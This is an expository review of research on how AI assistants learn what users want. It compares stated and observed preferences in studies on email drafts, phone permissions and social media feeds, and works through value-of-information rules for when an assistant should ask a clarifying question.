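On their first search, students were accurate 72% of the time with suggestions and 45% without. This is the fairest comparison, because practice could not have affected it. The suggestions took no extra time, as these searches averaged 7 minutes 39 seconds with them and 8 minutes 9 seconds without. Each group then searched again using the other version. Accuracy rose to 80% among students who now had suggestions and fell to 67% among those who no longer did, so a second search did not help by itself.

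The suggestions also led students to state more preferences, an average of 5.8 compared with 4.8 without suggestions. In a separate test on the public website, 63 people looking for housing added an average of 1.46 preferences during their search if they saw suggestions and 0.64 if they did not. Both groups took about the same number of rounds.

Chatbots already show examples, but COSHOP suggests that they often use them poorly. When a simulated buyer asked for more detail about an item, the models often just repeated features she already knew about, including in 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations. Saracay and colleagues replaced that model's descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue. Buyers then became aware of 61% of their preferences, up from 44%, and the model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper would have to read those longer descriptions, which in the clothes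 catalogue could cover dozens of features per item.

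## Are inferred preferences more accurate than stated ones?

The answer depends partly on what researchers count as a correct prediction. Suppose the email user says she likes short emails, but on busy afternoons she sends 80 of the 100 long drafts her assistant offers. When she rereads all 100 at the weekend, she is happy with only 30. A model trained on her reactions predicts that she will send every draft and is right 80% of the time. A model based on her stated preference predicts that she will reject every draft and is right 20% of the time. If the predictions are tested against her weekend judgement, the first model scores 30% and the second 70%.

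Most studies check predictions against users' later choices or ratings. Later choices favour models that learn from choices, because habits such as sending drafts unread affect both the training data and the test. Later ratings favour methods that ask people what they want, and they can also reward flattery. A judgement that the user makes with time and full information comes closest to her preference, but it is hard to collect and can still be wrong. In the experiment on clarifying questions, people accepted many faulty answers even with the full list of requirements on the screen.

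### Ranking reasons and choosing emails

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai and colleagues compared what people say they prefer with what they choose. Fifty people who handle email at work imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. Each person read 15 pairs of incoming requests and, for each pair, chose the one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 requests covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important sender or not, and routine or new. Participants then ranked the four features by importance.

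On average, people ranked urgency first (mean rank 2.06, where 1 is most important) and effort second (2.18). But in their choices across the 16 requests, how strongly they preferred to have help correlated with effort (0.60) and had almost no correlation with urgency.

Lai and colleagues then wrote three rules for predicting the choices. Each rule gives a request points for the features it has and predicts that the person will pick the request with more points.

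| Source of the points | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's rankings | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 57.7% |
| Equal points | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 58.9% |
| People's choices | 0 | 55 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 61.3% |

In one request, a director needs a timeline slide with updated percentages for a call in an hour. In another, a director wants the full quarterly summary for a review next week. Both are routine and come from an important sender, so the rule based on rankings predicts that people will want help with the slide, while the rule based on choices predicts that they will want help with the summary.

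Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from behaviour instead of asking people to describe their preferences. Their results support this only modestly. No rule did very well compared with always guessing the more common answer, which was right 55.2% of the time, and the best rule correctly predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the rule based on rankings. The best rule's points also came from the same choices it was tested on. This probably raised its score only slightly, since a machine-learning model tested on choices it had not seen scored 60.5%.

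The rule based on rankings was also a poor summary of what people said. They ranked urgency and effort almost equally, but the rule gave urgency a third more points. A fairer conversion from rankings to points would have made it much more like the rule with equal points. The survey listed urgency first and asked how much each feature mattered to an email being "worth drafting", which some people may have taken to mean worth answering at all.

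Comparing each person's ranking with their own choices gives better evidence that people misunderstand themselves. Even among people who were comfortable with AI, the correlation was only 0.09, although 15 choices are few for measuring four preferences. People's explanations also changed over time. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they wrote straight after a choice, but in 66% of their accounts at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because urgent emails are easier to remember, and because wanting to meet a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid work.

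The "behaviour" in this study was people's answers to a direct question about imaginary emails: "which of these two would you want help with?" Nobody accepted, edited or ignored a draft. The study therefore compares two ways of asking. Its results favour concrete choices over general self-description, but they don't show that silent observation works better than asking. A designer applying this result might replace a settings page with two of the user's recent emails and ask which one she would have liked help with.

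### Predicting permission decisions

Permission requests allow a more direct test of prediction against asking. When an app requests a user's location, researchers can compare the phone's prediction of her answer with the answer she gives. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) recorded apps' use of protected data on 36 people's phones for a week, and proposed a classifier that would decide when to ask the user.

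Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, built a classifier to predict whether a user would allow an app's request for data. Android phones had recently begun to ask users the first time an app requested a given kind of data, and to apply their answer from then on. Someone who shared her location to get local information might therefore also share it with advertisers. Asking every time was impractical because apps requested sensitive data about once every six seconds.

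The researchers installed modified software on the phones of 131 people and followed each person for about a month. Once a day, the phone picked a request an app had just made and asked whether the person would have allowed it. People wanted to refuse 60% of these requests. About half of the people gave nearly the same answer every time. The others varied their answers, depending partly on whether they could see that the app was running.

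| Method | Questions per person | Consistent users | Users whose answers varied | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything, as older phones did | 0 | 6% | 44% | 25% |
| Ask once per app and kind of data | 12 | 93% | 64% | 85% |
| Observe behaviour only | 0 | 93% | 56% | 75% |
| Ask, and also learn from other users' answers | 12 | nearly 100% | about 80% | 97% |

These percentages are medians, so half the users in each group got less accurate predictions than these percentages. The phone recorded behaviour such as web browsing, phone calls and how people locked their screens. This behaviour predicted consistent users' answers as well as 12 questions did, but for the others it was little better than tossing a coin.

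In a study by Wijesekera and colleagues, people's earlier answers improved predictions more than their observed behaviour did. The model was right 83.9% of the time when it used basic facts about each request plus observed behaviour, and 92.2% of the time when it used those facts plus the person's earlier answers. The method needed far fewer questions than asking about every request, but its accuracy depended on asking some.

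The model also made fewer serious mistakes. When the phone asked once per app, it released data against the user's wishes in 10% of decisions. An early version of the model, which needed about 24 questions, reduced this to 4.2%. Wijesekera and colleagues consider such errors worse than wrongly blocking an app, because a user can grant access later but can't take data back. With one request every six seconds, or 14,400 a day, even a 3% error rate would mean more than 400 mistakes a day, though many would be repeats.

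AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight, need a wider range of data than phone apps do, and a designer can't list all of it in advance. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data a tool requested, people could answer "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no for now and be asked again later. The researchers then gave a language model each person's earlier decisions and confident predictions based on people who had decided similarly, and had it predict that person's other decisions.

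The model's predictions of whether users would allow a request were right 85.1% of the time. Keeping only its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the user would have had to decide the other three-quarters. With only a description of the person and no earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time. People allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so allowing every request would have been more accurate. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%.

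Wu and colleagues also tested only the "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of those people gave. The 85.1% therefore covers only cases in which people were willing to set a fixed rule. It is little evidence of how well the assistant would do when they wanted to decide for themselves.

Overall, the model granted about 15% of the requests that people would have refused and refused about 15% of those they would have allowed. These error rates varied by subject. In finance, it refused 28% of the requests that people would have allowed. For payment details, it refused 87.5% of them, which would leave an agent unable to complete a purchase. In social matters, it erred more toward granting requests, allowing 23% of those people would have refused.

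People's own answers are a doubtful standard for accuracy. In Wu and colleagues' study, when people mistakenly thought a tool needed certain data, they shared it 78% of the time. An assistant that predicted these answers perfectly would share the same unnecessary data. A better standard would be what the person would decide if she knew what the task required, but the assistant can't learn that from her past mistakes or from the careless answers people give when a system asks too often, a problem Serramia and colleagues warn about.

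Predictions are less accurate when people's decisions depend on fine details. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 169 people to judge nine ways of passing on the same piece of private information, ranging from a vague remark that named nobody to a full account with names. People accepted about half of the nine. GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of the answers correctly without any history, and 72.5% when it also saw the person's answers in six other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 60.6% to 72.0%, and most smaller models stayed below 65%.

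For most models, the history reduced one kind of error but increased the other on at least some of the nine versions. Of the 12 models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer errors of both kinds on every version. Some failures came from putting general norms ahead of the individual's preferences. In one case, a coach told a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 described the user as usually relaxed about sharing but stricter where someone had a professional duty of confidentiality. It predicted that the user would object to all nine versions, but the user had accepted them all.

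If an assistant has no record of a person's past decisions, a description of the person is a weak substitute. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models profiles of 1,000 people from five earlier privacy studies and tested how well the models predicted each person's answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when given people's experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy, and 36.3% when given no information about them. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so these scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no decisions. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference.

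In a user's profile, privacy attitudes often predicted less than experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the *privacy paradox*, the finding that people who say they worry about privacy often share their data anyway. But the difference was tiny. With Gemini 3 Flash, attitudes alone gave 38.6% and experience alone 39.3%, and with another model the order was reversed. The more notable result is that general descriptions of any kind helped little. Like the email study, this suggests that a few specific decisions reveal more than a broad statement such as "I care about privacy".

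### Engagement and what people say they want

The permission studies used people's answers both to infer their preferences and to check those inferences. Social media feeds usually learn instead from what people click on, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked whether such a feed shows people what they say they want to see.

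In February 2023, 806 American users of Twitter (now X) installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the site's algorithm had chosen for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, which the user would have seen without ranking. Each user then read both sets, mixed together in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

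People rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly higher than unranked ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings were spread). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the unranked ones. Yet Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, in which the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. By that measure, the algorithm had learned what people wanted, even though their ratings showed little improvement overall and a decline for political tweets.

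The political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. They also showed more hostility to the other side and left readers feeling worse about the people on it. A separate audit of Twitter, which Milli and colleagues describe, also found that the algorithm favoured emotional tweets. That finding alone doesn't show a conflict with users' wishes, because people might like emotional tweets, but the ratings do show one, at least for politics.

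Ratings can also mislead, because someone may enjoy an angry tweet and be reluctant to admit it, much as the email users may have been reluctant to say they wanted to avoid work. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged each tweet separately in a survey instead of scrolling past it. The effects on ratings were small enough that a different sample could plausibly change them. The increase in anger was much larger and also appeared when GPT-4 judged the tweets.

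### Impulse and considered preference

People may engage with things they don't want because they choose differently in the moment than they would on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model this conflict mathematically. The platform in their model aims to make its users better off but can observe only how much they use it.

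A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Someone opens a video app. Each of the first three videos is worth 2 points more to her than whatever else she would have done with the time, and each later one is worth 1 point less than that alternative. She decides calmly whether to open the app, but impulsively when to stop watching. If she watches five videos, she gains $3 \times 2 - 2 = 4$ points. When the platform makes its videos harder to turn off, she watches eight, and her gain falls to 1 point. If she watches ten, she loses 1 point and deletes the app.

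Until she left, the platform's records showed steady improvement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* derives both patterns: long sessions that give the user very little, and rising use that ends with people quitting "cold turkey". More use can also be good for the user. If the platform had made the later videos better, so that each was worth 1 point more than the alternative, ten videos would have given her 13 points. The platform can't distinguish this increase in use from the harmful one by counting the videos she watched.

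The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how often impulse and reflection conflict. They probably conflict less over email drafts than over an endless feed, since a draft has an obvious end and the user has to live with the result. But the distinction still applies to drafts, so an assistant that gives more weight to deliberate reactions, such as rewriting a paragraph, should come closer to the user's considered preference, even if it predicts her next click less well.

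Some researchers have tried to build this distinction into recommender systems. Milli and colleagues describe one method that uses passive engagement only as far as it helps predict what people say they value. Another method uses data on when users come back. The person with the video app shows why this might work, since how long she watched depended on impulse, but she decided calmly whether to open the app again.

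A feed could instead rank posts directly by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. It was bound to score well on people's ratings because it was built from them. A real platform would have to predict ratings for millions of posts that nobody had rated.

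The simulated feed became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other. People's considered preferences can evidently be partisan too. However, half of the available tweets had come from Twitter's algorithm, and readers might have welcomed more civil posts from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and people did not get more tweets from their own side. The ratings alone would not have produced that result, because the researchers had to decide that less hostility was better.

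## When is a question worth its cost?

A client asks to move Thursday's meeting, and the email assistant has to reply. It is 70% sure that the user wants to agree. Otherwise, she wants to keep the original time. Suppose the right reply is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If the assistant agrees without asking her, the expected value is 0.7. If it asks and she answers correctly, the reply will be right, but answering takes time and attention worth $c$ to her. Asking is therefore worth $1 - c$, so the assistant should ask if $c$ is below 0.3.

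A question's cost has to be measured in the same units as the reply's value. If the right reply saves the user ten minutes and that saving counts as 1, a question that takes the user one minute has a cost of 0.1 and is worth asking, while one that takes five minutes has a cost of 0.5 and isn't.

Her answer may also be wrong, perhaps because she misremembers her diary. If she is right 90% of the time, asking is worth $0.9 - c$ and the limit falls to 0.2. If she is right only 70% of the time, the limit is zero, because an answer that contradicts the assistant's guess is then no more reliable than the guess.

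Now suppose the assistant shows her the reply before sending it, and she can correct a wrong one at cost $d$. Acting is worth $0.7 + 0.3(1 - d)$, or $1 - 0.3d$, so the assistant should ask only if $c$ is below $0.3d$. This limit is lower than $d$ because a question interrupts her every time, while she has to make a correction only 30% of the time. If a correction costs 0.2, the limit is 0.06.

This assumes she notices every mistake. If she catches only half of the wrong replies, the limit rises from 0.06 to 0.18. In the experiment on clarifying questions, when the chatbot asked no questions, people accepted 39% of its faulty answers unchanged, so a designer can't count on users to correct its mistakes.

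The general form of this calculation is the *value of information*, which decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for a question $q$ as

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_{a}\text{EU}(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_{a}\text{EU}(a).$$

$\text{EU}(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ given what the assistant believes now, and $\text{EU}(a \mid y)$ is its expected utility after the assistant hears answer $y$. The value of a question is how well the assistant expects to do if it hears the answer and then picks the best action, minus how well it expects to do if it picks the best action without asking. In the example, this is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. The assistant should ask the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and act without asking if no question's value exceeds its cost.

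### Horvitz's two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability $p$ that she would want her calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted it, or opened it with a draft appointment filled in.

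Each of these choices has one utility if she wants the calendar and another if she doesn't. Horvitz left the numbers to the designer or the user. Suppose they are as follows.

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

The expected utility is $p$ for opening the calendar, $0.8 + 0.1p$ for asking, and $1 - 0.5p$ for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when $p$ is below 33%, asking is best between 33% and 89%, and opening the calendar is best above 89%. LookOut only has to compare its estimate of $p$ with these two thresholds.

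The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If a question became more disruptive and both of its utilities fell by 0.2, asking would never be the best choice. LookOut should then do nothing below a probability of 67% and open the calendar above it. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so acting requires a higher probability. A lower one is enough when she is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

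A question can also be less disruptive if it comes at a better moment. Horvitz timed how long several people read a message before opening their calendars, and found that they usually waited longer when the message was longer. So LookOut waited longer before making an offer when a message was longer. When it couldn't work out which day a message referred to, it could show the whole week, which was still useful and required no question. The paper doesn't measure whether these choices saved people time.

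### Sharing a goal without knowing it

The rule assumes that the assistant has the same goals as the user, including not wasting her time. Researchers formalise this assumption as an *assistance game*, also called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", a name from a 2016 paper. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The assistant has a reason to ask questions, because it does worse when it doesn't know the goal, but also a reason to limit them, because the user's effort lowers the reward they share.

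The assistant can also learn from what the human does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives the example of a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person is building one of two shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. After each of her moves, the robot updates its probabilities for the two shapes. The size of the update depends on what she would have done if she had wanted the other shape. If both shapes need a block on the side, seeing her place one there doesn't help the robot work out which shape she wants. She could help it by starting with a block that only her shape needs, even if that isn't the quickest way to build.

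*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that let both players learn nearly optimal strategies through repeated play. But most earlier work on assistance games used toy problems with at most about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* scales up to a building game like Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Requests in everyday language pose a further problem because nobody can list everything a user might mean.

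### REVOIR, step by step

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method that uses a language model to infer what a user wants. Suppose a user asks, "Who won the World Cup?" The model proposes a few likely goals and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the scores to weights that add up to 100%, say 60% for men's football, 25% for women's football and 15% for rugby.

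REVOIR then estimates the value of answering immediately. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each possible meaning, and REVOIR takes the weighted average. An answer that gives only the men's football champions might score 1 for the first meaning and 0 for the others, for an average of 0.6. An answer that lists all three winners might score 0.8 whichever one the user meant, with a small deduction for the extra reading. A good answer can therefore make a question much less valuable even if the user's meaning remains unclear.

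To value a question, REVOIR simulates the user's reply. For each possible meaning, the model writes the reply that a user with that meaning would give. REVOIR updates the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates its score. It averages these scores and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and replying. The result is the value of asking, $V^{\text{ask}}$. REVOIR does this for several candidate questions and asks the best one if

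$$V^{\text{ask}} > V^{\text{act}},$$

where $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting, also net of its cost. In the example, a question that reveals which World Cup the user meant is worth $1 - c$ and the list of winners is worth 0.8, so REVOIR should ask if $c$ is below 0.2.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR also simulates the correction and adds the value of a second attempt to $V^{\text{act}}$. It sets the chance of a correction at one minus the largest weight, which is 40% here. Answering "men's football" is then worth $0.6 + 0.4(1 - d)$, so REVOIR should ask a question instead only if $c$ is below $0.4d$. This is the rule from the email example with a different probability.

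Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for a user who has hidden preferences like "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users included in its examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions on these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions.

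In this test, the penalty for each question was just 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. REVOIR therefore gained almost nothing by saving the user's time, so it must have stopped asking mainly because it predicted that more questions wouldn't improve the result. This is good evidence that REVOIR can recognise useless questions, but the test shows little about how well it would weigh a useful question against a realistic penalty.

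A second test, on ambiguous factual questions, penalized messages only when they exceeded a word limit, which researchers could raise or lower to vary the penalty. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the assistant's answer ended the conversation. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
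| REVOIR, low word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, high word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| REVOIR, but valuing only reduced uncertainty, high word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 3.8 | 0.541 |

With about two questions, REVOIR scored 0.042 higher than answering immediately, and nearly four more questions added only 0.016. The ordinary prompt did about as well as REVOIR for the number of questions it asked, so REVOIR's elaborate calculation gained little with this model. It helped more with GPT-5.4-mini, which asked very few questions and gave worse answers under ordinary prompts. Giving that model more time to reason didn't make it ask more questions.

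When users could correct the small model's answers, REVOIR needed only two to four questions and corrections in total and scored 0.56 to 0.57. It was the only method whose total fell when corrections were allowed.

Language models simulated the users in both tests. Human annotators checked 89 of the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer and agreed with 72. Real users may be less willing than simulated ones to correct an assistant repeatedly.

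REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Suppose an assistant has to book either a meeting room or a video call, depending on whether the user and a colleague will be in the same office. Each is equally likely to be in either of two offices. Knowing where one of them will be doesn't help without knowing where the other will be, so REVOIR would ask about neither, even if asking about both would be worthwhile.

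### Why uncertainty is a poor trigger

Many systems ask whenever their confidence is below some level, or choose the question with the highest expected information gain. Both approaches can waste the user's time on things that don't matter. The email assistant might have no idea whether she prefers to sign off with "Best" or "Regards". Asking would gain a full bit of information, but the answer is useless if she is happy with either. If the assistant is 95% sure that she wants to accept a client's new contract, asking gains only 0.29 bits, but it could prevent a very expensive mistake.

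Even an informative question about something important has no value if no possible answer would change the assistant's reply. Suppose the assistant, still 70% sure that the user wants to move Thursday's meeting (plan A), considers asking whether Thursday is a busy day. There is a one-in-three chance that she says yes, which would raise the probability of plan A to 90%. If she says no, it falls to 60%. The assistant follows plan A either way, and it is right 70% of the time on average, the same as if it had not asked.

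The results in the table fit this account. The version of REVOIR that valued only reduced uncertainty asked up to nine questions and still scored lower than the original. When users could correct it, its best score was slightly higher than the original's (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for the original.

A confidence threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games. In one, the assistant identified an animal, and a correct guess was worth 1. In the other, it diagnosed a patient from a real conversation with a doctor, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its best guess, and a question that would settle the matter costs 0.5. Asking would raise the expected score by 0.3 for the animal and 3 for the diagnosis, so the assistant should ask only about the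 diagnosis. With an 80% threshold it would ask about both, and with a 60% threshold it would ask about neither.

Dong and colleagues also tried tasks in which the assistant recommended flights or shopped online from a vague request. Across all the tasks and several costs per question, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is a strong result, since the alternatives were tuned for each task and cost. However, the method considered only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because it has to simulate every possible answer.

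### A draft can work as a question

An assistant can also learn from how the user responds to its proposals. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a user who accepts or rejects proposed changes to a piece of work. She may reject a change because she doesn't like it or because it is too large to check. The model gives the probability that she accepts as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big).$$

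Here $\Delta V$ is how much the change would improve the work for her, $d$ is the size of the change, and $g$ converts that size into how hard the change is to check. The parameter $\rho$ is how strongly that difficulty puts her off, and $\kappa$ is how decisively she responds. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability.

Neither small nor very large changes help the assistant learn the user's $\rho$. She finds small changes easy to check whatever her $\rho$ is, and she will almost certainly reject very large ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the most informative change is one she is more likely to reject than accept. In an example where $\Delta V = d$, $g(d) = d^2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, she would accept the most informative change only about 17% of the time.

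An assistant that always proposes what the user is most likely to accept may be slow to learn how large a change they can handle. But rejecting a long draft takes more effort than answering a short question. Zhu and colleagues tested their method only in simple simulations, where planning ahead helped when the main obstacle was the difficulty of checking changes.

### Question budgets

All these calculations need someone to choose a cost for each question. Dong and colleagues say that their method needs no tuning, but it still takes this cost as given. Users might find it easier to set a limit, such as three questions a day. A limit implies a cost for each question, because asking one now may rule out a better one later. If the assistant expects to have three questions worth 0.5 each in the afternoon, it shouldn't ask one worth 0.1 in the morning.

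In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to learn as much as it could from a limited number of questions about the picture a user wanted. They point out that the value of a question depends on what the picture is for. The type of wood in the table hardly matters in an image of a family having breakfast, unless the image is for a furniture catalogue.

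The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a natural request. The assistant asked questions of a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. It was rewarded in training for the share of missing details it recovered. Training raised that share from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. With no questions allowed, the assistant did no better than before training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

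The model didn't learn when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it usually asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average than when it had to ask one question for each missing detail. Training with simulated users who could lose patience didn't help, even in tests with impatient users.

Seventy-six people then tried the assistant before and after training. Each saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image that matched it, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The averages for each round were as follows.

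| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time for the round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got closer matches in less time, though they read and wrote more. Capping the number of questions can therefore be a poor way to limit effort, since an assistant can fit more into each question. People may also have stopped sooner with the trained assistant because its questions were tiring. Pranav M R and colleagues note that they didn't measure how demanding people found the task. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so they always knew the answer. Someone still deciding what she wants would probably get less out of each question.

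An assistant that has already learned from a user can save its questions for what she left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. The person may carefully keep the mug away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. Standard methods mistake this carelessness for a preference and waste their first questions correcting the error.

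Merker and colleagues' robot instead sorts the task's features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about those she neglected, and assumes that those that don't matter have almost no effect. It then shows her two ways of carrying the mug that differ in a feature she neglected, tells her what to look at, and asks which is better. In simulations where the robot asked few questions, starting from these corrected beliefs did up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a study with real users, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each helped, and they worked best together.

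### Several assistants and one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) consider a manager with several AI agents, each handling a different purchase. When an agent lacks a detail, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, it can search old records, ask the manager, or get on with other work. Each question takes up some of the manager's attention and may delay an answer that another agent needs.

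Whether an agent should ask a question depends on its other work as well as its uncertainty. If it has nothing else to do, it might as well search the records first, but if it still has prices to compare, it may do better to ask at once, because it can work while it waits. In one example, the agent has a 50% chance of finding the detail itself, and the manager is available half of the time. If the agent has one more piece of work to do, the most efficient way to finish the task raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%.

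Which question a manager should answer first depends on the other questions waiting as well as on urgency. Suppose purchase A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the detail it needs in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If these are the only two purchases, the manager should answer A first. If there is also a purchase C that only the manager can settle, it is better to answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C.

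Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The method assumes that each agent knows its chance of finding the missing detail and that the manager always answers correctly. Real agents would have to estimate that chance, and people answering a stream of questions will make mistakes.

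### Ambiguity that no question removes

The answer to a question about a lasting preference can be useful many times. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user likes short emails, and that she loses 0.05 in value from each email of the wrong length and 0.3 from being asked a question. Asking would prevent an average loss of only 0.015 for one email, but 0.6 for forty emails, which is enough to justify the question. If the assistant would learn the right length from her first correction, however, asking would prevent an average loss of only 0.015 even over forty emails. Asking about lasting preferences is therefore most useful when the user's reactions are too rare or too ambiguous to learn from.

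Some uncertainty remains no matter how many questions the assistant asks. Suppose someone wants the living-room lights dimmed on half of all evenings, depending on her mood. Asking what she usually prefers won't improve the assistant's predictions. Asking "Shall I dim the lights?" would tell it what she wants tonight, but it would be just as uncertain tomorrow. A guess will be wrong half the time, so if fixing a mistake takes her effort $d$, asking is worthwhile only if it takes her less than $0.5d$. Answering takes about as much effort as flicking a switch, so the assistant should usually guess.

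An and colleagues, who proposed that home assistants distinguish ignorance from real variability, suggest several ways to handle variability. The assistant could alternate between acceptable options, choose the one that is easiest to undo, or ask only when a lot depends on the answer. When the problem is ignorance, the question should address what the assistant doesn't know. An assistant that knows little about a user might ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it already knows that she likes them closed when she works at her screen, it should ask whether she is working there now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant can wait.

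It can be hard for an assistant to tell whether a person's choices really vary or whether it lacks the information to predict them. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should gather more evidence only while its predictions are still improving. But predictions can also stop improving because the assistant is missing something. For example, a person might dim the lights whenever a particular friend visits, which would look random to an assistant that can't tell who is in the room. Asking why the person dims the lights would then be more useful than asking many more questions about which setting they want.

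In a shared home, two people may want different things. Asking more questions can clarify what each person wants without settling what the assistant should do. An and colleagues suggest that the assistant could point out the disagreement, propose an easily reversed compromise, or follow a rule the household has already agreed on.

### Checking predictions at random

A value-of-information rule relies on the assistant's probabilities, so an assistant that is 99% sure of something false will see little value in asking and may never discover the mistake. Paul Christiano's proposal in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* addresses this by asking at random. The system acts on its prediction of what a human overseer would say, as Christiano's approval-directed agent Arthur does. With a small probability, such as 0.001%, it also consults the overseer.

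The overseer can answer long after the system has acted, so the system learns to predict a careful judgement. Christiano suggests recording the details of some decisions and checking whether the AI or a person in a hurry is better at predicting what people conclude after long thought.

He gives two reasons why the probability of a real consultation can't fall to zero. Overseers who never answer forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs examples to learn from. A capable predictor might need few examples, just as someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to dropping them without having seen one dropped. A weaker predictor would need regular consultations, though many similar systems could share the answers.

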